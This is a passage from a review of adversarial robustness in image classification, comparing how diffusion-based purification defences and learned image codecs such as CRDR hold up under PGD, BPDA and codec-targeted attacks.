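| CRDR, high realism | 61.72 | 35.88 |

Räber and colleagues call these results comparable, but CRDR's accuracy falls by nearly half when PGD runs for 400 steps instead of ten. The diffusion figures come from the 2023 evaluation, and the table has no 400-step results for either diffusion defence.

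The team also ran a small test on 64 images, which took two A100 graphics processors two days. They attacked a weaker, nine-step version of the improved defence with 100 PGD steps at 8/255. After adjusting for clean accuracy, they estimated its robust accuracy at 19.9% and described this as only slightly higher than CRDR's. But CRDR's accuracy at the same budget and number of steps was 8.86%, less than half as much. The gap depends on how one scores a random defence, which can get the same image right on one run and wrong on the next. Only 14.1% of the images were classified correctly at all 100 steps, or about 10% after the same adjustment, which is close to CRDR's accuracy.

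The measured robustness of diffusion defences has also fallen as attacks improved. In one setting, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 71.3% in the original evaluation to 51.1% in a later one and 45.8% in *ADBM* (2024). *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) warns that the randomness of these models may itself mask gradients.

Newer methods have made modest progress. *NADD* (Nguyen and Ta, 2026) reached 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, 2.07 points above the previous best, by using more noise throughout the process. Nguyen and Ta describe existing diffusion defences as impractically slow.

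*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) helps explain why diffusion defences are harder to attack than JPEG. Basic BPDA works poorly against a diffusion model because the model, unlike JPEG, substantially alters even clean images. A realistic codec should cause the same problem to a lesser degree. In *Keep It Real*, basic BPDA left high-realism CRDR with 56.4% accuracy, while an attack using the codec's true gradients reduced it to 35.9%. *Shared Vulnerabilities* also found that purification rarely restores the original image and mostly smooths the perturbation or redirects its effect.

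### Learned codecs can have weaknesses of their own

A learned codec is a neural network, so it can have adversarial examples. In *T-MLA*, Kalmykov, Dibo and colleagues (2025) made invisible changes to images that severely damaged the output of several learned codecs. A 2026 review, *End-to-End Learned Image Coding*, describes further attacks of this kind and notes that some transfer between codecs, so an attacker may not need the exact model.

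However, damaging the picture is not the most efficient way to change its label. When Räber and colleagues attacked only the codec at 4/255, ResNet-50 still classified 55.7% of images correctly with high-realism CRDR, far more than under white-box PGD. Codec attacks may be more dangerous in systems that also store or display the reconstructed picture.

Learned codecs also don't always beat older ones against unaware attackers. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) compared codecs that reduce a face picture to between 512 and 1,024 bytes. JPEG 2000 removed adversarial perturbations best in almost every test. The paper's own learned codecs, designed to preserve a person's identity, were the worst at 512 bytes against larger perturbations. Stronger compression helped the older codecs remove much more of the attack but made almost no difference to the learned ones.
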